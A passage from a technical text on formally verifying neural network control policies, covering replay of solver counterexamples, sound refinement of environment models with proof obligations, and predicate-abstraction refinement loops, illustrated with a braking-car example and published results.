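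The user then has to search for a full state that fits the counterexample. One way is to choose settings for the link, run the connection until the ten-entry histories are full, and compare the measurements with those in the counterexample. If they match, the replay can start from that state. If the search fails, the user still doesn't know whether the counterexample is spurious, unless they can prove that no full state fits.

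Guessing values that are missing from a counterexample can falsely confirm it. If the car's counterexample gave only the position, a user might start the simulator at 10 metres with a guessed speed of 9 metres per second. The car would crash after two seconds, but the start condition excludes that speed.

Pensieve is easier to replay because its runs start at the beginning of a video, when one chunk has arrived at the second-lowest bitrate and the rest of the history is zero. The environment sets the download times, and a user can make a chunk of size c arrive in d seconds by setting the throughput to c/d. If the counterexample keeps the playback buffer at 4 seconds even though every chunk arrives in one second, the simulated run differs from it after the first download. The result of the replay then depends on whether the policy still chooses the lowest resolution when given the simulator's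 larger buffer.

A simulator may also generate packet losses randomly, with no way to force a loss at a particular step, so the user can only run it repeatedly. If a violation occurs with probability p in each run, about 3/p independent runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For p = 0.001, that is 3,000 runs. If the violation requires eight independent losses in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent, it is 3 × 10¹⁶ runs. One violating run confirms the violation, but no feasible number of safe runs could rule out a violation this rare. It is usually better to change the simulator so that the user can set each loss.

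### Violations that never end

A finite replay can confirm a collision but not, by itself, a liveness violation, which the solver represents as a cycle that contains no good state.

The replay can confirm the cycle if the complete simulator state returns to exactly the same value and the environment can repeat its choices. A deterministic policy will then repeat its actions too, so the run can repeat forever. Repeated observations are not enough. In the violation of Aurora's second property, the network's inputs repeat while the sending rate keeps falling, so the simulator state is different each time. Once the rate reaches its minimum, the complete state may repeat as well, so the user should look for the cycle from that point on.

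Even a thousand steps without a good state would not show that the policy never reaches one, since it could do so at step 1,001. A policy can also violate a liveness property without repeating a state, and Eliyahu and colleagues point out that bounded model checking cannot detect such violations. Their Pensieve properties avoid this difficulty because they concern a fixed number of chunks, so a replay of that length is conclusive.

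In a finite system, repeating an abstract cycle a limited number of times is enough to determine whether it is real. Clarke and colleagues show that one abstract cycle may correspond to several real cycles of different lengths, which may begin only after several rounds. But if a group contains m concrete states, a run that passes through it more than m times must visit one of them twice, which completes a real cycle. In their traffic-light example, "go" stands for green and yellow. A real light cannot stay in "go" for three steps in a row, so the endless run of "go" is spurious. This argument gives no bound when a group contains infinitely many states, as groups typically do when the policy reads real numbers.

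### One failed replay does not clear the path

Even if one run is spurious, the query's other runs may still be real, including any that follow the same abstract path. An abstract path is a sequence of conditions, one for each step, such as "no collision, no collision, no collision, collision".

This can happen with the car if its start condition is widened to allow any speed from 4 to 5 metres per second. With the loose model, the solver may still return the run that starts ten metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, and its replay ends a metre short of the wall, as before. But a car that starts from the same distance at 4.6 metres per second is 5.4 metres from the wall after one second and 0.8 metres after two. By then it has slowed to 1 metre per second, which carries it 0.2 metres past the wall, so the policy is unsafe even though the first counterexample was spurious.

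The exact test keeps the path, replaces the loose transitions with the real ones, and solves again. Let R(s, s′) hold when the concrete environment can move from s to s′ under the policy, and let Pᵢ be the condition that the path places on the i-th state. The query is

I(s₁) ∧ R(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ P₁(s₁) ∧ … ∧ Pₖ(sₖ)

The start state is free again, so the query covers all start states at once. The solver returns SAT if some real run follows the path and UNSAT otherwise.

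For the car, the calculation fits on a few lines. Let the start position be 9 + t and the start speed 4 + u, with t and u both between 0 and 1. Under the exact equations, the positions and speeds are

x: 9 + t, 5 + t − u, 1 + t − 2u, 1 − 2u

v: 4 + u, 4 + u, t, 0

With the original start condition, u = 0 and the last position is 1 for every t. The query is UNSAT, so the whole path is spurious. With the wider condition, the car reaches the wall within three seconds exactly when u is at least ½, which means a start speed of at least 4.5 metres per second.

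For finite systems, Clarke and colleagues run this test on sets of states. They begin with all the start states in the first group on the path, compute every successor that lies in the second group, and so on. The path is real if none of these sets is empty. In one of their examples, twelve states form four groups of three. The successive sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {9} and the empty set, so no run follows the path past the third group. Replaying a single run from state 1 could show that this run stops, but not that every other run does.

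With a neural policy, the exact test can take as much computation as the original query, because it again needs a copy of the network for each step. Eight copies of Aurora's 48 neurons give a worst-case effort of about 2³⁸⁴. Actual solving times can be far shorter (whiRL's eight-state Aurora queries finished within hours), but they grow quickly with the length of the path. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, avoid this computation by testing one concrete candidate in each round of refinement.

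The solver may also be unable to handle the exact dynamics, which is often why the modeller simplified them. When Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, for example, they could not encode the product of Pensieve's throughput and download time. An exact test that leaves both quantities free needs a solver that supports such products.

The test takes less computation when the query fixes more of the path. If the query specifies whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative, the network becomes linear. If the dynamics are also linear, the query becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly even with many variables. An UNSAT answer then rules out only the runs with that pattern of signs, and other runs along the path may have a different pattern.

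### When the counterexample is a region

When a verifier that propagates sets of states cannot prove safety, it returns a region of states that may contain a failure, rather than a single run. Replay then means sampling many states from the region and running the policy from each.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured how often such regions contain real failures. They also use the regions to further train their policies, which are decision trees that choose an action by comparing one variable at a time with a threshold. In one of their two tasks, MountainCarContinuous, a car in a valley has to swing back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top of a hill. The property requires it to get there within 200 steps. The car starts at rest, at any position in an interval 0.2 units wide.

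König and colleagues divided this interval into 1,024 regions and tried to verify six policies on each. They also simulated 1,024 episodes per policy from each region. They found no proof for 2,737 of the 6,144 combinations of policy and region. In 2,698 of these, or 98.6 per cent, at least one simulated episode missed the goal. Over-approximation could therefore have caused at most 39 of the missing proofs, and at most 18 for any one policy.

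The true number may be lower than 39, because sampling can miss a rare failure. If 1,024 random episodes all succeed, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the region's start states fail. Failures can be much rarer than that. In CartPole, the other task König and colleagues studied, a policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart. They found a tree that failed from only 12 of 10⁸ sampled start states. A test with 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such a failure.

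There is good reason not to expect a rate of 98.6 per cent elsewhere, because the share of counterexamples that are real depends on how often the policy really fails. These policies failed often, with no proof for nearly half of the regions. If a policy is perfectly safe, every counterexample is spurious, however precise the model.

The task was also unusually easy to sample. Each region was an interval about 0.0002 units wide, which 1,024 episodes cover densely. CartPole's start states have four dimensions, so a grid of 1,024 points would have fewer than six per dimension. The verifier also used the same known, deterministic equations as the simulator, so it did not have to represent an unmeasured network link or leave any environment choices free.

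Results for CartPole show how much the rate can change even with the same verifier. König and colleagues compared 18,581 boxes of states with the smallest boxes that could hold their true successors. The median excess was at most 0.02 per cent of the width in any dimension. But when a slightly oversized box crosses one of the tree's thresholds, the verifier must split off an extra piece and follow it under a different action, so small errors grow over many steps.

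They took the part of the start region that led to the first reported violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes were safe beyond the step of the original violation. That violation was therefore spurious in those cases, although the same policies might still fail later.

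## Tightening the constraints without excluding real behaviour

The replay traced the car's false collision to one transition, from six metres at speed 4 to two metres at speed 4. The loose model allows it because the next speed can be anything from 0 to v. To remove it, the engineer adds a constraint C to the transition relation:

T′(s, s′) = T(s, s′) ∧ C(s, s′)

The refined relation T′ must contain every transition of the concrete environment and exclude the spurious one. Failing to exclude the spurious transition does little harm, because the solver can return the same run again. Leaving out a real transition is much harder to notice, because the solver then tends to return UNSAT, which is the answer the engineer was hoping for.

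### The proof obligation

The old relation T already contains the set R of real transitions. T′ therefore contains them too, provided that C holds for each one. A separate query can establish this:

R(s, s′) ∧ ¬C(s, s′)

The query checks whether the concrete environment can make a move that the new constraint C forbids. If the result is UNSAT, C is safe to add. If it is SAT, C is wrong, and the solver's values describe a real transition that C would delete. Anyone relying on a result obtained with T′ must first prove that the query is UNSAT, which is the proof obligation for the refinement.

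The query covers a single step, so it needs at most one copy of the network, and often none, however long the runs in the main query are. For the car, the engineer can let a be any non-negative number instead of the network's output. This proves slightly more than necessary, and the proof remains valid after the team retrains the policy.

UNSAT results from before the refinement also remain valid, including the one for the car at k = 3, because every run of T′ is a run of T. Only the queries that returned SAT need to be rerun.

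If the real dynamics are nonlinear, a network verifier cannot take R as it is, but the obligation can use a larger relation that contains R and has only linear constraints. A SAT answer may then be spurious, as in the main query. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues handle such answers in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), where they check that a learned model stays within a distance ε of the true dynamics. They enclose the dynamics between linear bounds and use Marabou to search for a point where the error could exceed ε. If Marabou returns one, they evaluate the true dynamics there. If the actual error is within ε, they split the region in two and compute tighter bounds for each half.

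Even a small published example shows why the obligation deserves its own query. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate whiRL with a network that has two inputs, both between −1 and 1. When the output is positive, each input may rise by up to ½ in the next step, and otherwise each may fall by up to ½. They unroll this for three steps, with inputs x₁ and x₂ in the first copy, x₃ and x₄ in the second, and x₅ and x₆ in the third. The constraint should therefore compare x₁ with x₃. As printed, it compares x₁ with x₂, which belong to the same state, so it rules out every start state whose two inputs differ by more than ½. This is presumably a slip in the indices, since the surrounding text makes the intention clear, but a solver given the printed formula would still exclude those states.

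### A false proof

For the car, a natural first attempt is

v′ ≤ v − a

since braking with strength a takes a off the speed. The constraint does exclude the spurious transition: at six metres the network outputs 3, so the next speed can be at most 1. With the original start condition the query at k = 4 becomes UNSAT, and the real car is indeed safe.

The constraint is still wrong, because the model also requires v′ ≥ 0. Whenever a is greater than v, the two conditions contradict each other and the state has no successor. The real car stops in that case, but the model excludes this run.

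To see the damage, start the car at ten metres with a speed of 4.5. These are the real values:

| Step | x | v | a | v − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| 3 | 0 (collision) | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The car reaches the wall at step 3, but in the model the state at step 2 has no successor, because the next speed would have to be at most −7. The model's other runs from this start also end at step 2, where the car's speed is at most 1 and it is at most two metres from the wall, a distance at which the network outputs at least 7. A query with k = 4 needs three consecutive transitions, so the solver returns UNSAT for k = 4 and every larger k. To the engineer, these results look like a proof of safety over any horizon, even though the car hits the wall after three seconds.

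Checking the proof obligation would have revealed the error. The check looks for values that satisfy both v′ = max(0, v − a) and v′ > v − a. One solution is v = 1, a = 8, v′ = 0, which is the transition missing from the model.

Dead ends like this one can also be detected with the main query. If the engineer drops the condition that some state is bad, the query checks only whether the model has any run of k states. A real car always has a next state, so the answer should be SAT, but here it is UNSAT. The answers can also contradict each other as k grows. Suppose the car may start anywhere from nine to ten metres away, at any speed from 4 to 5. With k = 3 the wrong model correctly returns a collision, because a car that starts at nine metres and speed 5 is at four metres after one second and a metre past the wall after two. With k = 4 it returns UNSAT, although extending the run by a second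 cannot remove the earlier collision. Neither symptom appears when a bad constraint deletes only some of a state's successors, so the engineer still has to check the obligation even if both are absent.

### The constraint that works

The repair is to let the speed stop at zero:

v′ ≤ max(0, v − a)

No values can satisfy the new obligation, v′ = max(0, v − a) and v′ > max(0, v − a), so the constraint excludes no real behaviour. It does exclude the spurious transition, since 4 is greater than max(0, 4 − 3) = 1.

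The query at k = 4 is small enough to work through by hand. Let the car start at 9 + t metres, with t between 0 and 1 and a speed of 4. The network does not brake at that distance. The refined model still allows any speed w from 0 to 4 after the first second, because it gives only an upper limit. Then

x₁ = 5 + t, where the network outputs 4 − t

x₂ = 5 + t − w, which is at least 1 + t

v₂ ≤ max(0, w − 4 + t)

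x₃ = 5 + t − w − v₂

If w is at most 4 − t, then v₂ is 0 and x₃ = 5 + t − w, which is at least 1 + 2t. If w is greater than 4 − t, then x₃ is at least 5 + t − w − (w − 4 + t) = 9 − 2w, which is at least 1 because w is at most 4. The car therefore stays at least one metre from the wall through step 3, and the solver returns UNSAT. This time the model has runs of four states, including all the real ones. When the car starts at ten metres with speed 4.5, the solver also returns the real collision, with positions 10, 5.5, 1 and 0.

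The refined model is still not exact, since it lets the car slow down more than the policy commands. This causes no spurious counterexamples for this property, because a slower car ends up further from the wall. The proof also covers a car with stronger brakes than the one in the equations.

### From one bad point to a region

A constraint that forbids only the transition refuted by the replay is valid, since no real transition goes from (6, 4) to (2, 4). However, the solver can then return the same run with a next speed of 3.99, and after that 3.98. Any speed of 2 or more causes a collision from two metres away, so the solver can choose any other speed between 2 and 4. Forbidding every speed within 0.001 of each refuted one would take 1,000 rounds, and it would cover only cars at exactly six metres and speed 4.

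Tsukada and colleagues prove that the same counterexample never recurs in a refinement loop that keeps its earlier refinements, but they also give an example in which such a loop never ends. In that example, the counterexamples are integers, and each refinement excludes all integers below some bound. An infinite bound would end the loop at once, but the loop runs forever if every bound is finite.

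A useful refinement therefore has to state why the transition is impossible, in a form that applies to other transitions too. It helps to first discard the values that played no part. *NeuroAbs* (2026), a method for checking chip designs, does this with a counterexample in which a selector bit is 0. That bit makes the result depend on a single signal instead of the sum of two register values, so the method restores the exact definition of that signal. In the car's case, the position matters only through the braking strength, which leaves a relation between v, a and v′. Replacing the numbers 4, 3 and 4 with these variables leads to the valid constraint.

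Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic face the same problem and have worked out systematic answers. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026), in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, replace each nonlinear term with a new variable and add linear facts about it when a solution turns out to be false. In one of their examples the formula is x² ≤ x and x ≥ 2, with p standing for x². The linear solver proposes x = 2 and p = 1. Adding "if x = 2 then p = 4" would repair that point and leave x = 3 open. They add instead

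if x ≥ 2, then p ≥ 2x

which is true of every square. Together with p ≤ x, it gives 2x ≤ x, which is impossible for x ≥ 2, so the second round ends with UNSAT.

For products of two variables, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA*, use the plane that touches the surface xy at the false point. Their method would suit Pensieve, whose throughput and download time must multiply to the size of the chunk. Take a chunk of 1.2 megabits, and write d for the download time in seconds and r for the throughput in megabits per second. Suppose the solver proposes d = 1 and r = 0.1, whose product is only 0.1. The starting point is the identity

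(d − 1)(r − 0.1) = dr − 0.1d − r + 0.1

If d is at most 1 and r is at least 0.1, or the other way round, the left side is zero or negative. Since dr has to be 1.2, it follows that

0.1d + r ≥ 1.3

This and its attached conditions are linear, so a network verifier can accept them. Refuting one point has now excluded every download of a second or less with a throughput from 0.1 up to 1.2 megabits per second, and every throughput of 0.1 or less with a download time from 1 second up to 12. It does not exclude points where both values are smaller, such as 0.9 seconds at 0.05 megabits per second. To exclude those, the modeller can add that d ≤ 1 and r ≤ 0.1 never hold together, because their product would then be at most 0.1.

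Unlike the queries that fixed the download time, these constraints exclude no real downloads. Cimatti and colleagues justify the correctness of their method in the same way. Every fact they add is true of real multiplication, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the original system.

### What the available changes cost

A more precise constraint usually needs fewer rounds of refinement but makes each round slower. For example, the car's valid constraint contains a maximum, so the solver must consider two cases at every step, one where the car stops and one where it keeps moving. Since max(0, v − a) is a ReLU applied to v − a, the upper line that verifiers use to relax a ReLU can replace it, which removes the need for separate cases. That line depends only on the range of v − a.

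For speeds from 0 to 4 and braking strengths from 0 to 9, v − a ranges from −9 to 4. At step 1, the car is five to six metres from the wall and brakes with a strength between 3 and 4, so v − a ranges only from −4 to 1. The table compares the resulting constraints, using the original start condition.

| Constraint on the next speed | Lowest possible x at step 3 | Cases per step | Answer at k = 4 |
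|---|---|---|---|
| v′ ≤ v (the loose model) | −3 | 1 | SAT |
| v′ ≤ 4(v − a + 9)/13, at every step | about −1.8 | 1 | SAT |
| v′ ≤ (v − a + 4)/5, at step 1 only | 0.2 | 1 | UNSAT |
| v′ ≤ max(0, v − a), at every step | 1 | 2 | UNSAT |

The line for the wide range excludes the original spurious transition but not the collision. The line for the narrow range is enough for a proof without extra cases, but it is valid only within that range. At the start, where the car coasts at speed 4, it would limit the next speed to 1.6 and exclude the real transition. Such a constraint must therefore include the range on which it holds as a condition. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) does this for functions such as the sine by computing an interval on which a tangent line is guaranteed not to cross the curve.

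*Linking variables within a step* is the change that Pensieve needs. A linear link adds almost no computation and can even speed up the search, since it leaves the solver fewer free values. A nonlinear link needs conditional constraints like the ones above, and each condition adds cases. Extra constraints can slow the solver even when they are valid. Dančo and colleagues added a rule that equal inputs give equal products whenever a solution broke it, and their solver then solved 12,421 of 25,444 test problems instead of 14,011.

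*Linking successive steps* prevents combinations that no single run could produce. Suppose a verifier uses the car's exact equations but, after each second, keeps only a range for each variable. After two seconds it has positions from 1 to 2 and speeds from 0 to 1, so it can pair position 1 with speed 1 and report a collision. In any real run, the position at that point is 1 more than the speed, so position 1 occurs only with speed 0. A k-step query keeps such links automatically but requires a larger formula.

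Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off between tightness and running time using *OVERT*, their method for verifying policies in nonlinear environments. In their test, a pendulum had to stay above a certain angle for 25 steps. Computing a separate range after every step gave bounds too loose to prove this for either of two networks. Linking the steps in blocks of ten, ten and five proved it for both, but raised the running time for the larger network from under 4 minutes to just under 12.

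*Splitting into cases* helps only if each case gets its own tighter bounds. Akinwande and colleagues prove, for their enclosures of nonlinear dynamics, that dividing an enclosure without recomputing it leaves it unchanged, while computing new bounds for the two parts never loosens it and often tightens it. The location of the split also matters. If the car's range from −9 to 4 is split at 0, the two lines reproduce the maximum exactly. If it is split at −2, the car can still leave six metres with a next speed of 2, which is just enough to hit the wall. Two cases per step can produce up to 2⁷ = 128 combinations over seven transitions, although solvers usually discard many early.

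*An exact piecewise-linear relation*, such as v′ = max(0, v − a) or the rule for Pensieve's playback buffer, removes the looseness permanently, and its proof obligation is trivial. Where one is available, it is usually the best choice, because it may slow the solver less than expected. Sidrane and colleagues approximate curves with straight segments, and each extra segment adds yes-or-no choices to the solver's search. In their experiments, those choices slowed the solver far less than those from the network's neurons, so the researchers could use enough segments to keep the largest relative error below 2 per cent.

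If the solver accepts nonlinear constraints, an environment model can combine an exact relation with one that is easier to solve. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) keeps the exact nonlinear constraints and adds linear approximations of them. The approximations follow from the exact constraints, so the formula has the same solutions as before, and the solver can use the linear parts to rule out large regions quickly.

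### Checking the model against recorded runs

Before proving anything, the engineer can test a refined model against runs from the simulator. Each run is a list of states, and every pair of consecutive states must satisfy T′. The engineer can check this by substituting each pair into T′, without a solver.

The real run from ten metres at speed 4 exposes the wrong constraint v′ ≤ v − a on its third transition:

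| Real transition | a | v − a | v′ | v′ ≤ v − a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) → (6, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| (6, 4) → (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (2, 1) → (1, 0) | 7 | −6 | 0 | no |

A recording that stopped after two seconds would have passed. The recorded runs therefore need to include unusual situations, in this case a car that brakes to a standstill. Runs that end in a real violation are especially valuable, since a model that excludes such a run cannot support a proof that the violation never happens. For DeepRM, one recorded "wait" during which a new job joined the queue would show that the published transition relation is too tight.

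The check needs a small tolerance for rounding, because a correct constraint may hold with equality, as in the first two rows. It also needs values for every variable in the model, including any the policy does not observe.

The same comparison can reveal faults in a verifier. Sidrane and colleagues also ran the pendulum problem on another tool, NNV, which they had adapted for the purpose. For the last five of the 25 steps, the sets of states it computed no longer contained the states that the pendulum actually reaches. The researchers suspect numerical errors, because the sets had by then grown to a width of around a million. They also simulated a million runs of the pendulum and plotted the results inside their own sets. Such a simulation can prove a set wrong if a state falls outside it, but it cannot prove that the set contains every reachable state.

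### Bounds fitted to data

Recorded runs can be used to test constraints, but a constraint inferred from them may exclude real behaviour that they do not cover. Suppose an engineer has thousands of recordings of the car, all starting at speed 4, in which the position never falls below one metre. The constraint x′ ≥ 1 fits every recording but is false for a car that starts at speed 4.5. Adding it to the model immediately makes any query about a later collision UNSAT, because the constraint restates the safety property.

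Most fitted bounds have the same weakness in a less obvious form. A bound chosen to fit a set of recordings will always pass a check against those recordings, so the check provides no evidence for it. New recordings do provide some evidence, but only about situations like the ones they sample. The solver cannot find real transitions that the model leaves out, because it searches only those the model allows. Sidrane and colleagues likewise point out that if a learned model of an environment neither over-approximates nor under-approximates the true dynamics, finding no counterexample in it supports no sound claim about the real system.

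When the system's equations are unknown, a statistical claim about the model may be the best available. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points to methods that sample a system's behaviour and derive a probability that the resulting model is correct. Any safety result that relies on the model is then subject to that probability, which should be reported with the result.

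Data can still suggest a bound that someone then proves. Sidrane and colleagues choose the end points of their line segments by numerical optimisation, which may be slightly inaccurate. A poor choice loosens the bound but keeps it valid, because a line segment between two points on a convex curve never falls below the curve. They then shift each bound outwards by a small margin to allow for rounding.

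Samples can also become a proof when combined with a known limit on how fast a quantity changes. If Pensieve's 1.2-megabit chunk takes d seconds to download, the throughput is 1.2/d megabits per second. It follows from this equation, not from the samples, that the slope is never steeper than 1.2 between one and two seconds. With samples every 0.01 seconds, every download time in that range is within 0.005 seconds of a sample, so the true throughput is within 0.006 megabits per second of the value at the nearest sample.

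## Automating refinement with predicate abstraction

An engineer repairing the car's loose model had to notice what it lacked, write the missing constraint and prove it valid. A program that has the environment's exact rules in a form a solver accepts can do this work with CEGAR, the loop that splits groups of states to remove false runs. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann showed how to build the abstract models for a neural policy, a technique they named policy predicate abstraction. They still chose the predicates by hand, and the automatic refinement loop followed in 2023.

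### Grouping states under a policy

The original method covers environments whose variables are bounded integers, and policies that choose from a list of actions. Each action has a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the action is possible, and an update, which gives each variable's new value as a linear formula. An action may have several of these guard and update pairs, so a move can succeed or fail.

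The car example needs a few changes here. Let x be a whole number from −3 to 10 and v a whole number from 0 to 4. The policy now chooses between coasting and braking. Either way, the car covers v metres in the next second, so x := x − v. Coasting keeps the speed, while braking reduces it to 0 by the end of the second. Both actions have the guard x ≥ 1, so a run ends if the car reaches the wall. The network gives braking the score ReLU(9 − x) and coasting a fixed score of 2.5. The policy takes the action with the higher score, so it brakes at six metres or less and coasts at seven or more. The car starts at 9 or 10 metres with speed 4, coasts to 5 or 6, brakes, and stops at 1 or 2.

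As in the earlier method for chip designs, states that agree on every predicate form one group. Write π(s) for the action the policy chooses in state s. The abstract model has a transition from group A to group A′ under action l if there is a state s such that

s ∈ A, the guard of l holds in s, π(s) = l, and the update takes s into A′

With x ≤ 0 as the only predicate, the states fall into two groups, "before the wall" and "at the wall". The model has a transition from the first group to the second because a car one metre from the wall at speed 4 brakes too late, and this state is a witness for the transition.

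Each query looks for a witness to a single decision, so it needs only one copy of the network. The verifier must solve many queries, but unlike a k-step query, they do not grow with the length of the run. If no reachable group contains a bad state, the reachable groups together form an invariant, so the policy is safe for runs of any length.

Every real transition gives rise to a corresponding abstract transition, so the abstract model includes all real behaviour whatever the predicates are. A poorly chosen predicate wastes time but cannot remove a real transition, so new predicates, unlike hand-written constraints, do not need to be proved sound. The guards and updates must still describe the environment correctly, because changing the predicates only regroups states and does not correct errors in the rules.

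Vinzent and colleagues send the queries to Marabou, which treats whole-number variables as real numbers. If Marabou returns a position x of 6.75 metres, their tool tries again with x ≤ 6 and with x ≥ 7, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or shows that none exists. When they used only a general-purpose solver, the method rarely finished.

The experiments with hand-made predicates also showed how much the choice of predicates matters. With few predicates, each group covers a large region of the network's input space and the queries become slow, but the number of groups grows exponentially as predicates are added. The fastest runs usually used an intermediate number. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, the best set included every predicate except those about the cost of moves. On the same problems, a search with k-step queries got no further than seven steps in 12 hours,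 except in a small racing task. That task was also the only one in which listing every reachable state did not exhaust the memory.

### One round of refinement

The 2023 algorithm by Vinzent and colleagues starts with no predicates at all. In each round it searches the abstract model for a path from a start group to a group containing a bad state. If there is no such path, the policy is safe. Otherwise, a refinement procedure takes the path's start group and its sequence of actions, and works as follows:

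1. Starting with the shortest prefix of the sequence, ask a solver whether the environment permits it. The question is whether some start state in the start group can take these actions and then satisfy the guard of the next one or, at the end of the sequence, the unsafe condition. The query ignores the policy, so it contains no copy of the network.
2. If a prefix is impossible, add predicates that track the failed condition along it, and end the round.
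3. If the whole sequence is possible, take the concrete run that the solver returned.
4. Evaluate the network on each state of this run in turn. If it chooses the required action every time, report a real violation.
5. At the first state where it chooses a different action, add predicates that separate this state from others in its group, track them back to the start, and end the round.

Step 2 handles environment-caused spuriousness, where no start state can follow the path whatever the policy does. Step 5 handles policy-caused spuriousness, where the moves are possible in the environment but the policy does not choose them. The procedure ignores the groups in the middle of the path. Several abstract paths can share the same sequence of actions, so one refinement may deal with all of them.

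Steps 2 and 5 track a condition by computing its weakest precondition, which is exactly what must be true before an update for the condition to be true afterwards. For these updates, it can be found by substitution. A collision means x ≤ 0, and the update is x := x − v, so the car is one second from a collision when x − v ≤ 0. If it coasts for a second before that, substituting again gives (x − v) − v ≤ 0, or x − 2v ≤ 0. With all three conditions as predicates, each group records whether the car is at the wall now, and whether it would be there after one or two seconds at its present speed.

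The car takes five rounds:

| Round | Actions on the shortest abstract path | Why the path fails | New predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (one group holds both start states and bad states) | Environment: no start state is at the wall | x ≤ 0 |
| 2 | brake | Environment: the car is still at 5 or 6 metres | x − v ≤ 0 |
| 3 | coast, brake | Environment: the car is still at 1 or 2 metres | x − 2v ≤ 0 |
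| 4 | coast, coast, brake | Policy: the network brakes at 6 metres | x < 7, x − v < 7 |
| 5 | no path left | | |

In round 4 the environment does permit the path. Starting from ten metres, a car that coasts twice passes through positions 10, 6, 2 and −2, as in the first false collision. When the algorithm evaluates the network along this run, it finds that the policy coasts at ten metres, as the path requires, but brakes at six. The abstract model allows a second coasting step because it groups (6, 4) with (7, 4), the state with the car at seven metres and speed 4, where the policy does coast.

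The new predicate x < 7 separates these two states, and its weakest precondition, x − v < 7, holds in the states from which the car will be within seven metres a second later. In round 5, every path from the start group leads to a group where the policy always brakes, before the car is too close to stop. This proof covers runs of any length, whereas the earlier UNSAT answer at k = 4 covered only three seconds.

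### Separating states where the policy disagrees

Ideally, the new predicate in step 5 would state the policy's own choice, for example "the network coasts here". Vinzent and Hoffmann avoided this in an earlier workshop paper, *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, because each such predicate would add another copy of the network to the queries about single transitions, which otherwise need only one. They instead approximate the policy's decision boundary with simple limits on single variables, and offer two ways of choosing these limits.

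*Concretization exclusion* separates the failing state from every other state. For (6, 4) it would add two predicates for each variable, x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 7, and v ≤ 3 and v ≥ 5, although v ≥ 5 is never true for this car because its speed is at most 4. These predicates do not depend on where the policy would have chosen the required action.

*Witness splitting* also uses the witness. For each variable on which the failing state and the witness differ, it adds a limit at the witness's value. For the car, the two states differ only in position, so x < 7 is enough. The result depends on which witness the solver returns. If it had returned (8, 4), which is also in the group, the predicate would have been x < 8. Positions 6 and 7 would have stayed together, and the car would have needed another round.

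### Why testing one run is enough

Step 4 tests a single run instead of the whole path, which avoids the computation needed for the exact test. This does not risk a false proof, since a real violation remains a path in the abstract model however the states are grouped. However, the loop might test one failing run after another forever.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite, the loop ends after finitely many rounds with either a proof of safety or a real violation, whatever predicates it starts from. Every refinement splits at least one group of states. N states can form at most N groups, so N − 1 refinements are always enough. The car has 14 positions and 5 speeds, which makes 70 states, so it could have needed up to 69 refinements, but it needed only four.

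Each refinement separates two states that previously shared a group. An abstract path can be viewed as a chain of witnesses with jumps between them, where each jump connects two different states in the same group. In round 4, for example, the first witness may lead from (9, 4) to (5, 4), while the second starts at (7, 4). If the refinement separates the two ends of any jump, the claim holds. Otherwise, the tracked predicates keep the same values across every jump. The chain and the tested run differ on the tracked condition at the point of failure, so their start states must now differ on its weakest precondition. These start states previously shared a group because the procedure always takes the tested run from the path's start group.

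With real numbers there is no such limit, and the loop can run forever even for the car. Let x and v be real numbers, with the car starting anywhere from 9 to 10 metres at speed 4. The policy now coasts only above 6.5 metres. Suppose the tested run fails because the policy brakes at 6 metres, and the witness is a state at 6.8, where the policy coasts. The new predicate x < 6.8 leaves 6 in the same group as 6.6, where the policy also coasts, so the next predicate might be x < 6.6. Every witness lies above 6.5, so every split does too. Some coasting states therefore always remain in the same group as 6, and the loop never finishes even though the car is safe. Splitting halfway between 6 and 6.8 would solve this case, but the theorem would still not hold for real numbers in general.

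Policy predicate abstraction can still work on such problems, and any proof it finds is valid. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues applied it to the Turtlebot robot, with real-valued variables, to check whether the robot would ever drive into a wall k steps ahead. A finite set of predicates divides even infinitely many states into finitely many groups, so each abstract model is finite, but the sequence of refinements is not guaranteed to end.

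### Results on 27 policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested the refinement loop on 27 policies from three kinds of task, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per policy. In Blocksworld, there must never be too many blocks on the table. In the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, certain tile positions are unsafe, and in Transport a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Only some of the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies took the cost of moves into account.

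With witness splitting, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found violations in 6, and left 7 undecided. It decided all nine of the smallest networks, so every undecided policy had 32 or 64 neurons per layer. The proofs took between 9 seconds and almost the full 12 hours, and used 19 to 128 predicates.

The comparison was with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. The researchers translated each network into its input language and ran six of its methods, five of which can prove safety in principle. None proved any policy safe. nuXmv did find violations in the same six policies, and in three cases it was faster:

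| Unsafe policy (neurons per layer) | Steps to violation | Rounds | Policy-caused rounds | Time with witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignoring cost (16) | 2 | 26 | 18 | 281 s | 17 s |
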